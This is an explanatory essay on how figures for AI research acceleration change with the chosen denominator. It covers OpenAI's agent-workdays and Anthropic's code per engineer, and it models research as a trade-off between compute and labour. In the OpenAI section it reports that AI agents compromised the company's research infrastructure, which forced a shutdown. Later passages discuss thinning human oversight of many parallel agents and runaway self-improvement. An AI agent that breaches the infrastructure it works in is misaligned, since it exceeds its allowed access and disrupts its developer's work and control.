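# Choosing the denominator for AI research acceleration figures: researchers, compute, dollars or output

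## What an acceleration figure counts and what it is divided by

AI research acceleration is the speeding up of work on new AI systems, particularly with help from existing ones. The companies that build the most capable models use them to write code, run experiments and analyse results. These companies and some outside evaluators now publish acceleration figures, which are numbers offered as measures of how much faster or more productive AI research has become. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures can both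 be right because the first is a measure of code per engineer, while the second is a measure of benchmark progress per calendar year and isn't divided by any input.

### One developer's year

A hypothetical developer produces four times as much research this year as last year, while its research staff grows 1.6x, its research spending 2.5x and its research compute 3x. Research compute here means the computing power used for experiments, training and internal AI agents, not for serving customers.

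| Output divided by | Growth of that input | Acceleration figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (undivided) | – | 4x |
| Researchers | 1.6x | 2.5x |
| Dollars | 2.5x | 1.6x |
| Research compute | 3x | 1.33x |

The rule behind the table is short. Write Y for output and X for whichever input one picks as the denominator:

acceleration figure = (Y this year / Y last year) ÷ (X this year / X last year)

The result is above 1 only if output grew faster than the input. If research compute had grown 5x, the same 4x rise in output would be 0.8x per unit of compute, which is a slowdown.

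The per-dollar figure falls between the per-researcher and per-compute figures because spending growth is an average of staff growth and compute growth, weighted by each one's share of last year's budget. This assumes that prices stay constant and the whole budget goes to staff and compute. The numbers above fit a developer that initially spent about 36% of its budget on staff and 64% on compute. If most of the budget had gone to salaries, spending would have grown by closer to 1.6x, and the per-dollar figure would be closer to 2.5x.

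Y has to be the research done within the year, not the total built up so far. Suppose a developer's best model goes from 140 to 150 points on some capability index in one year and from 150 to 170 in the next. The developer's yearly progress has doubled, though the score rose only 13% in the second year.

One can also hold output fixed and measure how much less input it now takes. In a July 2026 note on ways to score AI agents, METR describes both the score at a fixed expenditure and the expenditure at a fixed score. The two measures give the same figure only when output is proportional to input. If the score rises with the square root of spending, an agent that doubles the score on a given budget also cuts the budget for a given score to a quarter, so its developer could honestly report either 2x or 4x. METR also says that expenditure should ideally cover all costs, including the cost of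 running experiments, and not only human time or the cost of running the agent.

### With and without AI, over time, and between developers

The table compares a developer with itself a year earlier. Often the reader wants to know something else, namely what AI contributed. That calls for a comparison of the developer as it is with the same developer, in the same year, without AI. The AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up that would vanish if the developer's researchers had no AI help, with staff and compute unchanged. Since staff and compute are the same on both sides, the denominator cancels, and the answer is the same per researcher and per unit of compute. (Compute that now runs AI agents would go back to experiments.)

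If the invented developer, with its larger staff and more compute, would have increased its output 3.2x without AI, the AI-attributable acceleration is 4 ÷ 3.2, or 1.25x. The 2.5x increase per researcher is then the product of 2x that would have happened anyway, much of it perhaps from more compute per researcher, and 1.25x from AI. This assumes that nobody there used AI the year before. If AI had already raised output by 1.1x that year, it accounts for only about 1.14x of the year-on-year rise (1.25 ÷ 1.1).

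Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), a response to a claim about an Anthropic model, gives a related definition. On one reading of "4x", Anthropic would be indifferent between its present position and one in which its technical staff had no AI but worked four hours for every hour they work now, without burning out. The post's author calls this "4x serial labor acceleration" and thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached it. This figure measures labour. If experiments have to wait for compute, four times the labour yields less than four times the progress, so 4x serial labor acceleration is compatible with a much smaller AI-attributable acceleration of research as a whole.

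Nobody observes the year without AI, and the substitutes are weak. One is an experiment. In February, METR (2026) described a study that compared software developers' tasks with and without AI, using 10 developers from an earlier study and 47 new ones, paid $50 an hour. Wider use of AI had made the comparison harder because some developers and tasks dropped out of the sample, and the speed-up among them could be much higher than among those that stayed. METR is redesigning the study. The other substitute is a survey. In one that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated how much more value they produced with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they had in mind earlier findings of a gap between perceived and actual gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that the bias can run both ways.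 Novelty inflates people's estimates, but people who are used to the tools expect more before they call a boost meaningful, and may stop thinking of an automated task as part of their job.

Comparisons over time are easier to make but harder to interpret, because the result reflects everything that changed in the interval. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. That figure is not divided by any input, such as researchers or compute. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, and a new training method can speed up progress whether or not an AI system helped to find it. Compute raises the same difficulty. Chan and colleagues note that if efficiency gains come from larger training runs, the faster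 progress may not be due to automation. In its work on Anthropic, METR therefore asked separately whether growth had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

A comparison of two developers at the same date depends on the levels of their inputs rather than on growth rates. A developer with far more compute per researcher than its rival will tend to show more output per researcher and less output per unit of compute, even if neither has become faster and both use the same AI tools.

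Most of the confusion about acceleration figures comes from mistaking one of these comparisons for another. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code is a comparison over time, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Anyone who reads it as "AI makes an engineer eight times as productive" is assuming that nothing else at the company changed in that period and that producing code is the same as producing research.

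### What goes on top of the fraction

The second assumption is the worse one. Research progress has no agreed unit, so every figure has some stand-in for it as the numerator.

Code is the easiest to count. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity over quality. Even if the code were just as good, coding is only part of a researcher's job. In a July note, METR (2026) estimates the gain in a researcher's output from the gain in code, using a standard economic formula in which output depends on code and on everything else. If code output rises by a factor M, coding takes up a share β of working time and nothing else speeds up, the researcher's output rises by a factor of M to the power β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, that is about 2.8x. The note's author took the share of one half from a rough median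 of what he heard from colleagues and others, and says he is very unsure of it. The gain is smaller if extra code depends more on the rest of the work to be useful than the formula assumes.

The tasks that developers can count tend to be well specified, so counts of completed tasks are less close to research than they sound. Chan and colleagues observe that benchmarks miss the ambiguous goals, long horizons and coordination between projects that real research involves. In theory, a large gain on some tasks also produces only a modest gain overall. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people, in which slow tasks hold back the rest. In this model, a small improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress by the size of the improvement times the machines' share of research spending. If machines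 account for 30% of spending, making them 10% better at what they already do speeds up progress by about 3%. That share falls as the machines improve, so each further gain on the same tasks adds less. Having machines take over new tasks helps more. Some figures measure the work put in rather than the tasks finished. OpenAI's agent-workdays, for example, are each eight hours of running time by one AI agent.

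A count of experiments can overstate how much researchers are learning. When AI makes experiments easy to set up, researchers will run many that they would earlier have thought not worth the trouble, so the average experiment teaches them less. Splitting a large experiment into small ones also raises the count. Research pays off unevenly too, and Chan and colleagues say of measures of researchers' performance generally that a long stretch that looks unproductive may come before a breakthrough.

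Points on a capability index avoid these problems because they measure the models that research produces rather than the research activity. Epoch AI's index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. But the points have no natural size. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally* compares them to IQ points, because the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model's assumptions, and the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. So "twice as many points per year" is a weaker claim than "twice as many chips per year". The measured trend also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* (April 2026) cautions that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not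 have sped up as much as the index, so it is unclear how far the faster trend extends beyond fields such as programming and mathematics.

### How economists divide research

Economists have long divided research output by research input, and the best-known attempt shows how much the result depends on the choice of input. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) ask whether a given amount of research still produces as much growth as it used to. (This is Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones, who wrote the task model.) The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of "effective researchers".

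The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, not a headcount. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year when a skilled worker earns $200,000 has 5,000 effective researchers, whether it employs 5,000 people and owns no equipment or employs 1,000 and spends the rest on machines. So this is a per-dollar measure, converted into people at that wage. An OECD chapter says that readers from outside growth economics often miss this.

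In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues measure research input as spending divided by the wage. They use spending because it covers equipment as well as people and gives less weight to less talented hires, who earn less. They divide by the wage because wages rise as an economy grows richer. In raw dollars, research would seem to grow less productive even if a fixed number of researchers could sustain the same growth forever.

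For the invented developer, if the skilled wage stays flat, effective researchers rise 2.5x and the acceleration figure is 1.6x, the same as the per-dollar figure. If the wage rises by 25%, effective researchers only double and the acceleration figure becomes 2x. The paper uses an economy-wide wage, the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. That seems a poor fit for a field where a few employers compete for the same people. If AI developers bid up each other's salaries, their number of effective researchers rises even if nobody new has joined.

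"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's Law as its main example. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35% a year, and the paper treats that rate as constant from 1971 onwards. The growth rate alone therefore shows neither acceleration nor slowdown. But the number of effective researchers working on chips increased 18-fold by 2014, so research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by that number, fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

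That factor depends heavily on whose research one counts. The fall is 8-fold when each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. With the same weighting, it is 352-fold for Intel and its competitor AMD together, and 347-fold for Intel alone. Intel's research budget in 1971 was 0.4% of the estimated industry total, and almost any firm that starts so small and survives will show a steep fall in output per unit of input. The same distortion could affect figures for a young AI developer.

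Plain division also assumes that, other things equal, twice the researchers would produce twice the ideas. They may well produce less than twice as many, because researchers duplicate each other's work. As a check, the paper also tests an exponent of 3/4 on research effort. With that exponent, the invented developer's 1.6x growth in staff alone would raise output only 1.42x, and output per researcher would fall to 0.89x even though nobody was working any worse. The paper keeps plain division for its main results, partly because the downward trend would remain even if the growth of research effort were halved.

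They also apply the method to the whole American economy, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The output measure is growth in total factor productivity, roughly the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, argue that nobody should use total factor productivity to measure innovation. If they are right, the 41-fold fall has no valid numerator. Their objection does not affect the 18-fold fall for Moore's Law, because its numerator is a count of transistors.

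## OpenAI's figures per researcher

OpenAI uses people as the denominator for most of its published figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers the company's research organisation up to mid-August. By then the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its staff worked. The median researcher used more than $600 a day of inference (computing power for running trained models), and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, both valued at the API list prices that outside customers pay. The number of experiments per "active experimenter" in August was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

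OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of 18 November puts the median researcher's usage in October at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. Agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays | Running time of all agents, in units of eight hours | Workdays of human labour |
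| $2,400 a day | Inference at list prices | One researcher, the median user |
| Record number of experiments | Experiments | People who run experiments |
| 46% success | Tasks that agents completed | Tasks that researchers gave them |

Agent-workdays and inference are inputs to research, although they are in the numerator here. OpenAI lists coding agents among those inputs, along with data, human labour and compute. So the 3.1 figure is one input divided by another, not an acceleration figure in the sense of output growth over input growth. If every researcher started three more agents and learnt nothing from them, the ratio would roughly double.

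The 3.1 figure measures agent running time per human workday, so it does not mean that research is three times as fast. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over several agents running at once. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the total includes failed attempts that agents retry, dead ends, and hours spent watching other jobs run.

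The steepest rise in agent use came while some of OpenAI's research had stopped. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes a chart showing the median researcher's daily spending staying at about $150 to $165 into July, then climbing to roughly $600 by late August. On 20 July OpenAI had temporarily shut down a service it used for training, because agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Other research went on, and some of the extra agent use may have gone into rebuilding what the shutdown disrupted. Willison guesses that spending rose because staff had just got access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A new model with a higher list price can raise the dollar figure even if the agents do no more work.

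### Who the researchers are and how long their days are

OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. The median researcher may therefore rarely design experiments. The usage figures cover most agent use, but not all.

A median doesn't show how much the heaviest users consume, which here is a great deal. If the top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day in August and the next four tenths at least $600, the average was at least $940 a day, even if everyone else used nothing. The same calculation for October gives at least $3,260. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, among staff who used its coding agent Codex daily, the 99th percentile in June was more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That is over 7.5 agent-workdays for one person, at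 about the time the research organisation as a whole was passing one agent-workday per human workday.

OpenAI says that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, which is true from September to October but not from mid-August to October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the September figures as $1,500 for the median and $11,000 for the 90th percentile. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the median was nearly twelve in mid-August, about seven in September and nearly ten in October. Over those two months the median roughly quadrupled, growing faster than the 90th percentile. That growth in the median fits Emberson's finding about researchers' use at API prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

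OpenAI's September and November figures for agent running time have different denominators. September's was 3.1 agent-workdays per workday of human labour. November's, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is 39.9 a week, or about 8 per human workday. The ratio would then have risen about 2.6-fold between mid-August and October, whereas dividing 5.7 by 3.1 gives a rise of 84%. If researchers work 60 hours a week and OpenAI counts that as seven and a half workdays, the October ratio is only 5.3. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the May figure as 0.5, which becomes 0.7 per human workday under the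 five-day assumption. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that, before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

### Success rates and experiments

The success rates are calculated per task, not per researcher. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded on tasks where it could determine the outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. A task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in, and over the previous six months people had done so at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In November, OpenAI described agents as completing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks "on their own", so the rates in the two reports may not measure the same thing.

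According to Infobae, OpenAI also warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect could be large, because success rates vary widely by type of work. OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models and serves them to users. At those rates, an agent given equal numbers of the two tasks would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to about 66%, even though the agent had not improved at either task.

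Experiments per active experimenter come closest to a measure of output per researcher, but the average depends on who counts as active. Suppose 100 people run ten experiments each, and agents then enable another 50 people, who ran none before, to run four each. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,200, but the average falls from ten to eight. The average can also rise just because people who used to run a few experiments a year hand them over to colleagues who run many.

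OpenAI notes that the rise in experiments coincided with wider use of Codex, and that its available compute "has also grown significantly since 2025". A researcher who gets twice the compute can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from an agent. Unless we know how much compute per experimenter grew, we can infer little about AI's effect from the rise in experiments.

### Anthropic's code per engineer

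Anthropic's eightfold figure has an output in the numerator, unlike OpenAI's agent-workdays. Anthropic reports that code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. The multiple depends a little on the baseline. Anthropic compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024 in one passage and "today" with 2021–2025 in another, and the multiple can't be exactly eight in both if 2025 was already higher.

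In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model at the time, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Both numbers are per person, but only the poll compares work with and without AI.

OpenAI also has a code figure, which The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* describes as a several-fold rise in code per active contributor across the whole company since before 2025. It is a poor match for Anthropic's number because it leaves out people who contribute no code and includes people who contribute code but do no research.

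### If agents count as staff

All these figures treat agents as tools that people use. One could also count them as workers, as the term "agent-workday" suggests. One human workday plus 3.1 agent-workdays would then make 4.1 workdays of input, up from one before agents arrived. If a researcher now produces twice as much as before, output per person has doubled, but output per workday has fallen to 2 ÷ 4.1, or 0.49 times its earlier level. Output per workday would rise only if each researcher produced more than 4.1 times as much as before, or more than about nine times as much at October's rate of about 8 agent-workdays.

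This treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, which is arbitrary. An agent may write in minutes what takes a person a day, or spend the night waiting for a training run to finish. Let *a* be the number of agent-workdays per human workday, *w* the worth of an agent-workday in human workdays, and *g* the factor by which output per person has grown since before there were agents. Then

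growth of output per workday = g ÷ (1 + w × a)

With *w* at zero, agents are mere tools and the result is output per person. With *w* at one, they are full colleagues.

OpenAI's November report has some evidence on *w*. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. If each of them ran about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, those 8 were together worth more to them than one engineer, so *w* averaged more than an eighth. Total input would then be more than two workdays per person, and output per person would have to more than double before output per workday rose at all. This is a stated preference of 28 people, who may also like agents for reasons other than output, such as not having to wait for a colleague. (OpenAI separately asked staff how much compute or headcount they would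 give up to keep their agents.)

A gain can remain after agents are counted as staff. For most of the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran less than one agent-workday per human workday. If Anthropic's engineers used agents at a similar rate, their total input was less than two workdays per human workday, even with *w* at one. Eight times the code per engineer would then still be more than four times the code per workday of input, though that figure remains open to the objection that it counts code.

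### When the human staff shrinks

A more basic problem with dividing by people is that output per researcher rises when their number falls, even if total output doesn't change. The table shows a hypothetical developer with 1,000 researchers who together run 3,100 agent-workdays a day. The developer cuts staff in steps, while the agents keep running and total output stays the same.

| Researchers | Agent-workdays per human workday | Output per person | Output per workday, agents included |
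|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1x | 1x |
| 500 | 6.2 | 2x | 1.14x |
| 100 | 31 | 10x | 1.28x |
| 10 | 310 | 100x | 1.32x |
| 1 | 3,100 | 1,000x | 1.32x |
| 0 | No value | No value | 1.32x |

Research at this developer has not sped up, yet output per person and agent-workdays per human workday both grow without limit as headcount approaches zero. With ten people left, one resignation raises both figures by 11%. With nobody left, both are undefined. The figure in the last column stays finite because its denominator also includes the agents, though it assumes that an agent-workday equals a human one.

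This matters because AI developers are aiming for the bottom of the table. OpenAI's next target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although it would still work under human supervision. A per-researcher figure is informative while people do most of the work and their number changes slowly. As automation nears completion, the figure mostly reflects how many people the company has kept on. A developer could also lower its figure by hiring. Dividing by the headcount of a fixed earlier year removes the problem, but with a constant denominator the figure only measures growth in total output.

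### What headcount is good for

Still, a company can take a headcount from its payroll, which is a large advantage over the alternatives. The worth of an agent-workday, for example, is much harder to measure. In a paper from GovAI, an AI governance research institute, Chan and colleagues include researcher headcount among their proposed metrics. They call it relatively straightforward for companies to track and a feasible starting point for outsiders working from public sources.

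The number of researchers also matters for oversight. Chan and colleagues argue that automation could lead companies to employ fewer researchers, leaving less human labour to check what AI systems do. Far smaller staffs could also leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a few people, with little to check them. Meanwhile, faster automated research produces more experiments, code and decisions to review.

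The ratio of agent time to human time is a sensible figure to publish for tracking human oversight. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a person who did nothing but review would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work; at 8, they would have seven and a half minutes. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers had at least 16 agents running at once, according to iXBT. Nobody reads everything that 16 agents do, but they may not need to, since Chan and colleagues also expect AI to help with oversight, and agents may spend much of their time waiting. The ratio goes to infinity as the number of people falls to zero, which is reasonable because there would then be no human oversight from within the research staff.

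Headcount is a less reliable basis for measuring acceleration than it looks, because the company decides who counts as a researcher. If the invented developer moves 200 infrastructure staff, who run one agent-workday each, from research to another department, 800 researchers and 2,900 agent-workdays remain. The ratio rises from 3.1 to 3.6, although the work is the same. If the developer instead replaces 200 employees with contractors who do the same work with the same agents, and counts the agents but not the contractors, the ratio rises to 3.9. Output per counted researcher would also rise by a quarter.

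Reassignments within the research organisation also make figures per researcher harder to interpret. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment (keeping models under control and in line with their developers' intentions) grew by 77% from January to September, partly because of new hires and partly because existing researchers switched to it. Those people all count as researchers, so if OpenAI's progress in model capabilities were divided by the size of its research organisation, each new hire in safety would make the company look less productive.

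## Research compute as the denominator

Dividing by research compute avoids the problem of a shrinking staff, because a laboratory with no researchers would still use compute. But as agents take over work from researchers, spending on that work moves from salaries to compute, so output per unit of compute can fall even while research speeds up.

### What research compute contains

Developers use research compute in three main ways. They run experiments, which here include training small trial versions of a model, testing training methods and generating synthetic data. They carry out final training runs, which produce the models they release. They also run agents for their own staff, which is a form of inference.

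The most detailed public breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024, when the company rented nearly all its computing power. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research. The accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two, which makes research $2 billion. Since outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs from the number of arithmetic operations each had probably taken or, for GPT-4.5, from the number of chips and the length of the run. The final runs came to about $500 million, so roughly nine tenths of the $5 billion went on something other than the final runs of released models. The press reports relied on investor documents from September 2024, which included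 projections for the last quarter.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. A developer behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, because it can learn from others which ideas work. Its output per unit of compute would then look good partly because other developers had already run the failed experiments. Only MiniMax fits this explanation, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

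Newer figures are less detailed. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's research compute would cost about $9 billion in 2025. It treats the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025 as all of Anthropic's research compute spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but that total includes compute for serving customers.

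None of these figures shows how much goes to agents. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) looked for data on the share of research spending that goes to inference and found none. They do quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it reached 10%, and if it started at 0.01%, it reached only 1%. For comparison, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that, once research was automated, the leading company would use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

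Chan and colleagues propose a metric that would fill this gap. Developers would report how many operations they use for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. A shift towards internal inference, especially relative to inference for customers, would suggest that AI was doing more of the research. The comparison with customers matters because a growing company uses more of both. Chan and colleagues think companies could do this fairly easily, since they already track compute closely, though they would need software to sort jobs by purpose. Getting companies to publish the figures is harder, because competitors could see how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. Many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest confidential reports to governments,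 perhaps published as industry totals. Companies would also categorise their work differently from one another, so the metric is better for tracking one company over time than for comparing companies.

### Operations, chip-hours, power or dollars

Even with a complete breakdown, one would have to choose a unit. Compute can mean arithmetic operations, hours of running time on accelerators (the specialised chips that AI developers use), electrical power or money. Denain and Wu convert operations to money with this formula:

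cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per accelerator-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the developer gets. It is usually lower in experiments than in final training runs, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and chips sit idle between runs. If utilisation is 30% in final runs and 10% in experiments, at the same price per chip-hour, a developer that spends 10% of its compute budget on final runs performs 25% of its operations in them. Reducing idle time would raise the number of operations without changing the bill.

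The units also give different results when a developer switches to new chips. Suppose it replaces every accelerator with one that performs three times as many operations per hour, draws 1.5 times the power and costs twice as much to rent, and its research output doubles. Output per unit of compute has then doubled if compute is measured in accelerator-hours, risen by a third if measured in power, stayed the same if measured in dollars, and fallen by a third if measured in operations.

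Outsiders mostly have dollar figures for research compute. OpenAI's projected spending on it rises from $5 billion to $9 billion, or 1.8x. The world's stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use as a stand-in for growth in experimental compute. If OpenAI's research output had tripled in 2025, the acceleration figure would be 1.67x using growth in spending and 0.91x using growth in capacity. OpenAI's figures for agent use are at list prices, while rented chips are counted at cost, so adding the two would make agents look like a larger part of research compute than they are.

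### How automation moves the figure

The developer in the table spends $36 million on staff and $64 million on research compute, the same proportions as the invented developer. It dismisses half its staff and has agents do their work, and its total output doesn't change.

| | Before | Agents cost as much as the staff they replace | Agents cost a third as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $36m | $18m | $18m |
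| Research compute | $64m | $82m | $70m |
| Output per researcher | 1x | 2x | 2x |
| Output per unit of compute | 1x | 0.78x | 0.91x |
| Output per dollar | 1x | 1x | 1.14x |
| Compute as a share of spending | 64% | 82% | 80% |

In the last column, automation has saved the developer $12 million, but output per unit of compute is down 9%. The fall comes entirely from moving work between budget lines. It would disappear if the developer counted only compute for experiments and training, which is $64 million in every column. A published figure per unit of compute therefore means little unless the developer says whether it includes agents' inference.

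If the developer can't get more chips, the compute for agents has to come from experiments. Total compute then stays the same, and output per unit of compute rises only if the agents' work is worth more than the experiments it displaced.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the capital share of AI R&D spending, shown in the bottom row of the table. It rises as compute replaces labour, and companies could calculate it from accounts they already keep. But it also rises when a developer trains a larger model, pays more for chips or wastes them. In the table, it is slightly higher when the agents cost more, although they do the same work.

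### How easily researchers can replace compute

Output per unit of compute can keep rising only if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

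- F is effective research effort, which drives improvements in algorithms.
- K is compute for experiments.
- L is cognitive labour, meaning human researchers plus any AI systems that can do their work. Compute that runs those systems counts here and not in K.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher.
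- ρ is just σ in a form that keeps the formula short.

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ). Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The next table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but compute for experiments stays fixed, with γ at 0.5 and both inputs starting at 1.

| σ | 10x labour | 100x labour |
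|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x |

Since K is fixed, these are also the increases in effort per unit of experimental compute. The increase cannot exceed 2x when σ is 0.5, however many agents the developer runs, but it has no upper limit when σ is 1 or above.

### Two estimates from one set of companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the past behavior of four developers: OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, one per company per year, although the years they list add up to 25. Following the definition of σ, they fit a line relating the logarithm of compute per employee to the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices, and take its slope as σ.

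In the baseline version the slope is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, developers bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose, as we would expect when one input can replace another.

In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run, because testing whether an idea works in the largest models may require an experiment close to their size, and that size keeps growing. This number is the developer's research compute divided by its training compute, times a factor x for how well smaller experiments predict large ones. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages because models grew faster than compute prices fell, yet developers spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they can't do without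 these experiments, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

With the same companies and prices, the estimate of σ is either far above 1 or about 0, depending on whether the unit of compute is an operation or an experiment at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The baseline, which counts operations, has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were right.

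Research compute is the weakest input. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that everything other than final runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs. An error of the same factor every year would shift the whole line without changing its slope, but a change in the true ratio over time would matter, particularly in the second version, where a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. They also had to use total headcount, because their source doesn't separate researchers from other staff.

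They ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. In the second version, σ stays well below 1 in every check. The baseline estimate is less robust than that description suggests. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89. A σ of 0.89 implies complements, though it is not far from 1.

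### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Whitfill and Wu's larger question was whether AI systems that improve their own software could set off runaway progress without any new chips. In their model, the answer depends mainly on σ. If σ is below 1, compute limits how far research effort can grow. Runaway progress would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that a fixed human staff could also have set it off, which they find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, runaway progress is at least possible.

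People who doubt that compute will be a bottleneck reply that clever researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose better ideas, design tests more carefully and try things at small scale first. In the second version, this reply is a claim about x, the number of useful experiments that can be run with the compute for one frontier run. If results carry over from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed, which assumes that AI systems will be no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If they are better, x rises, and the same compute yields more research progress even with σ near zero.

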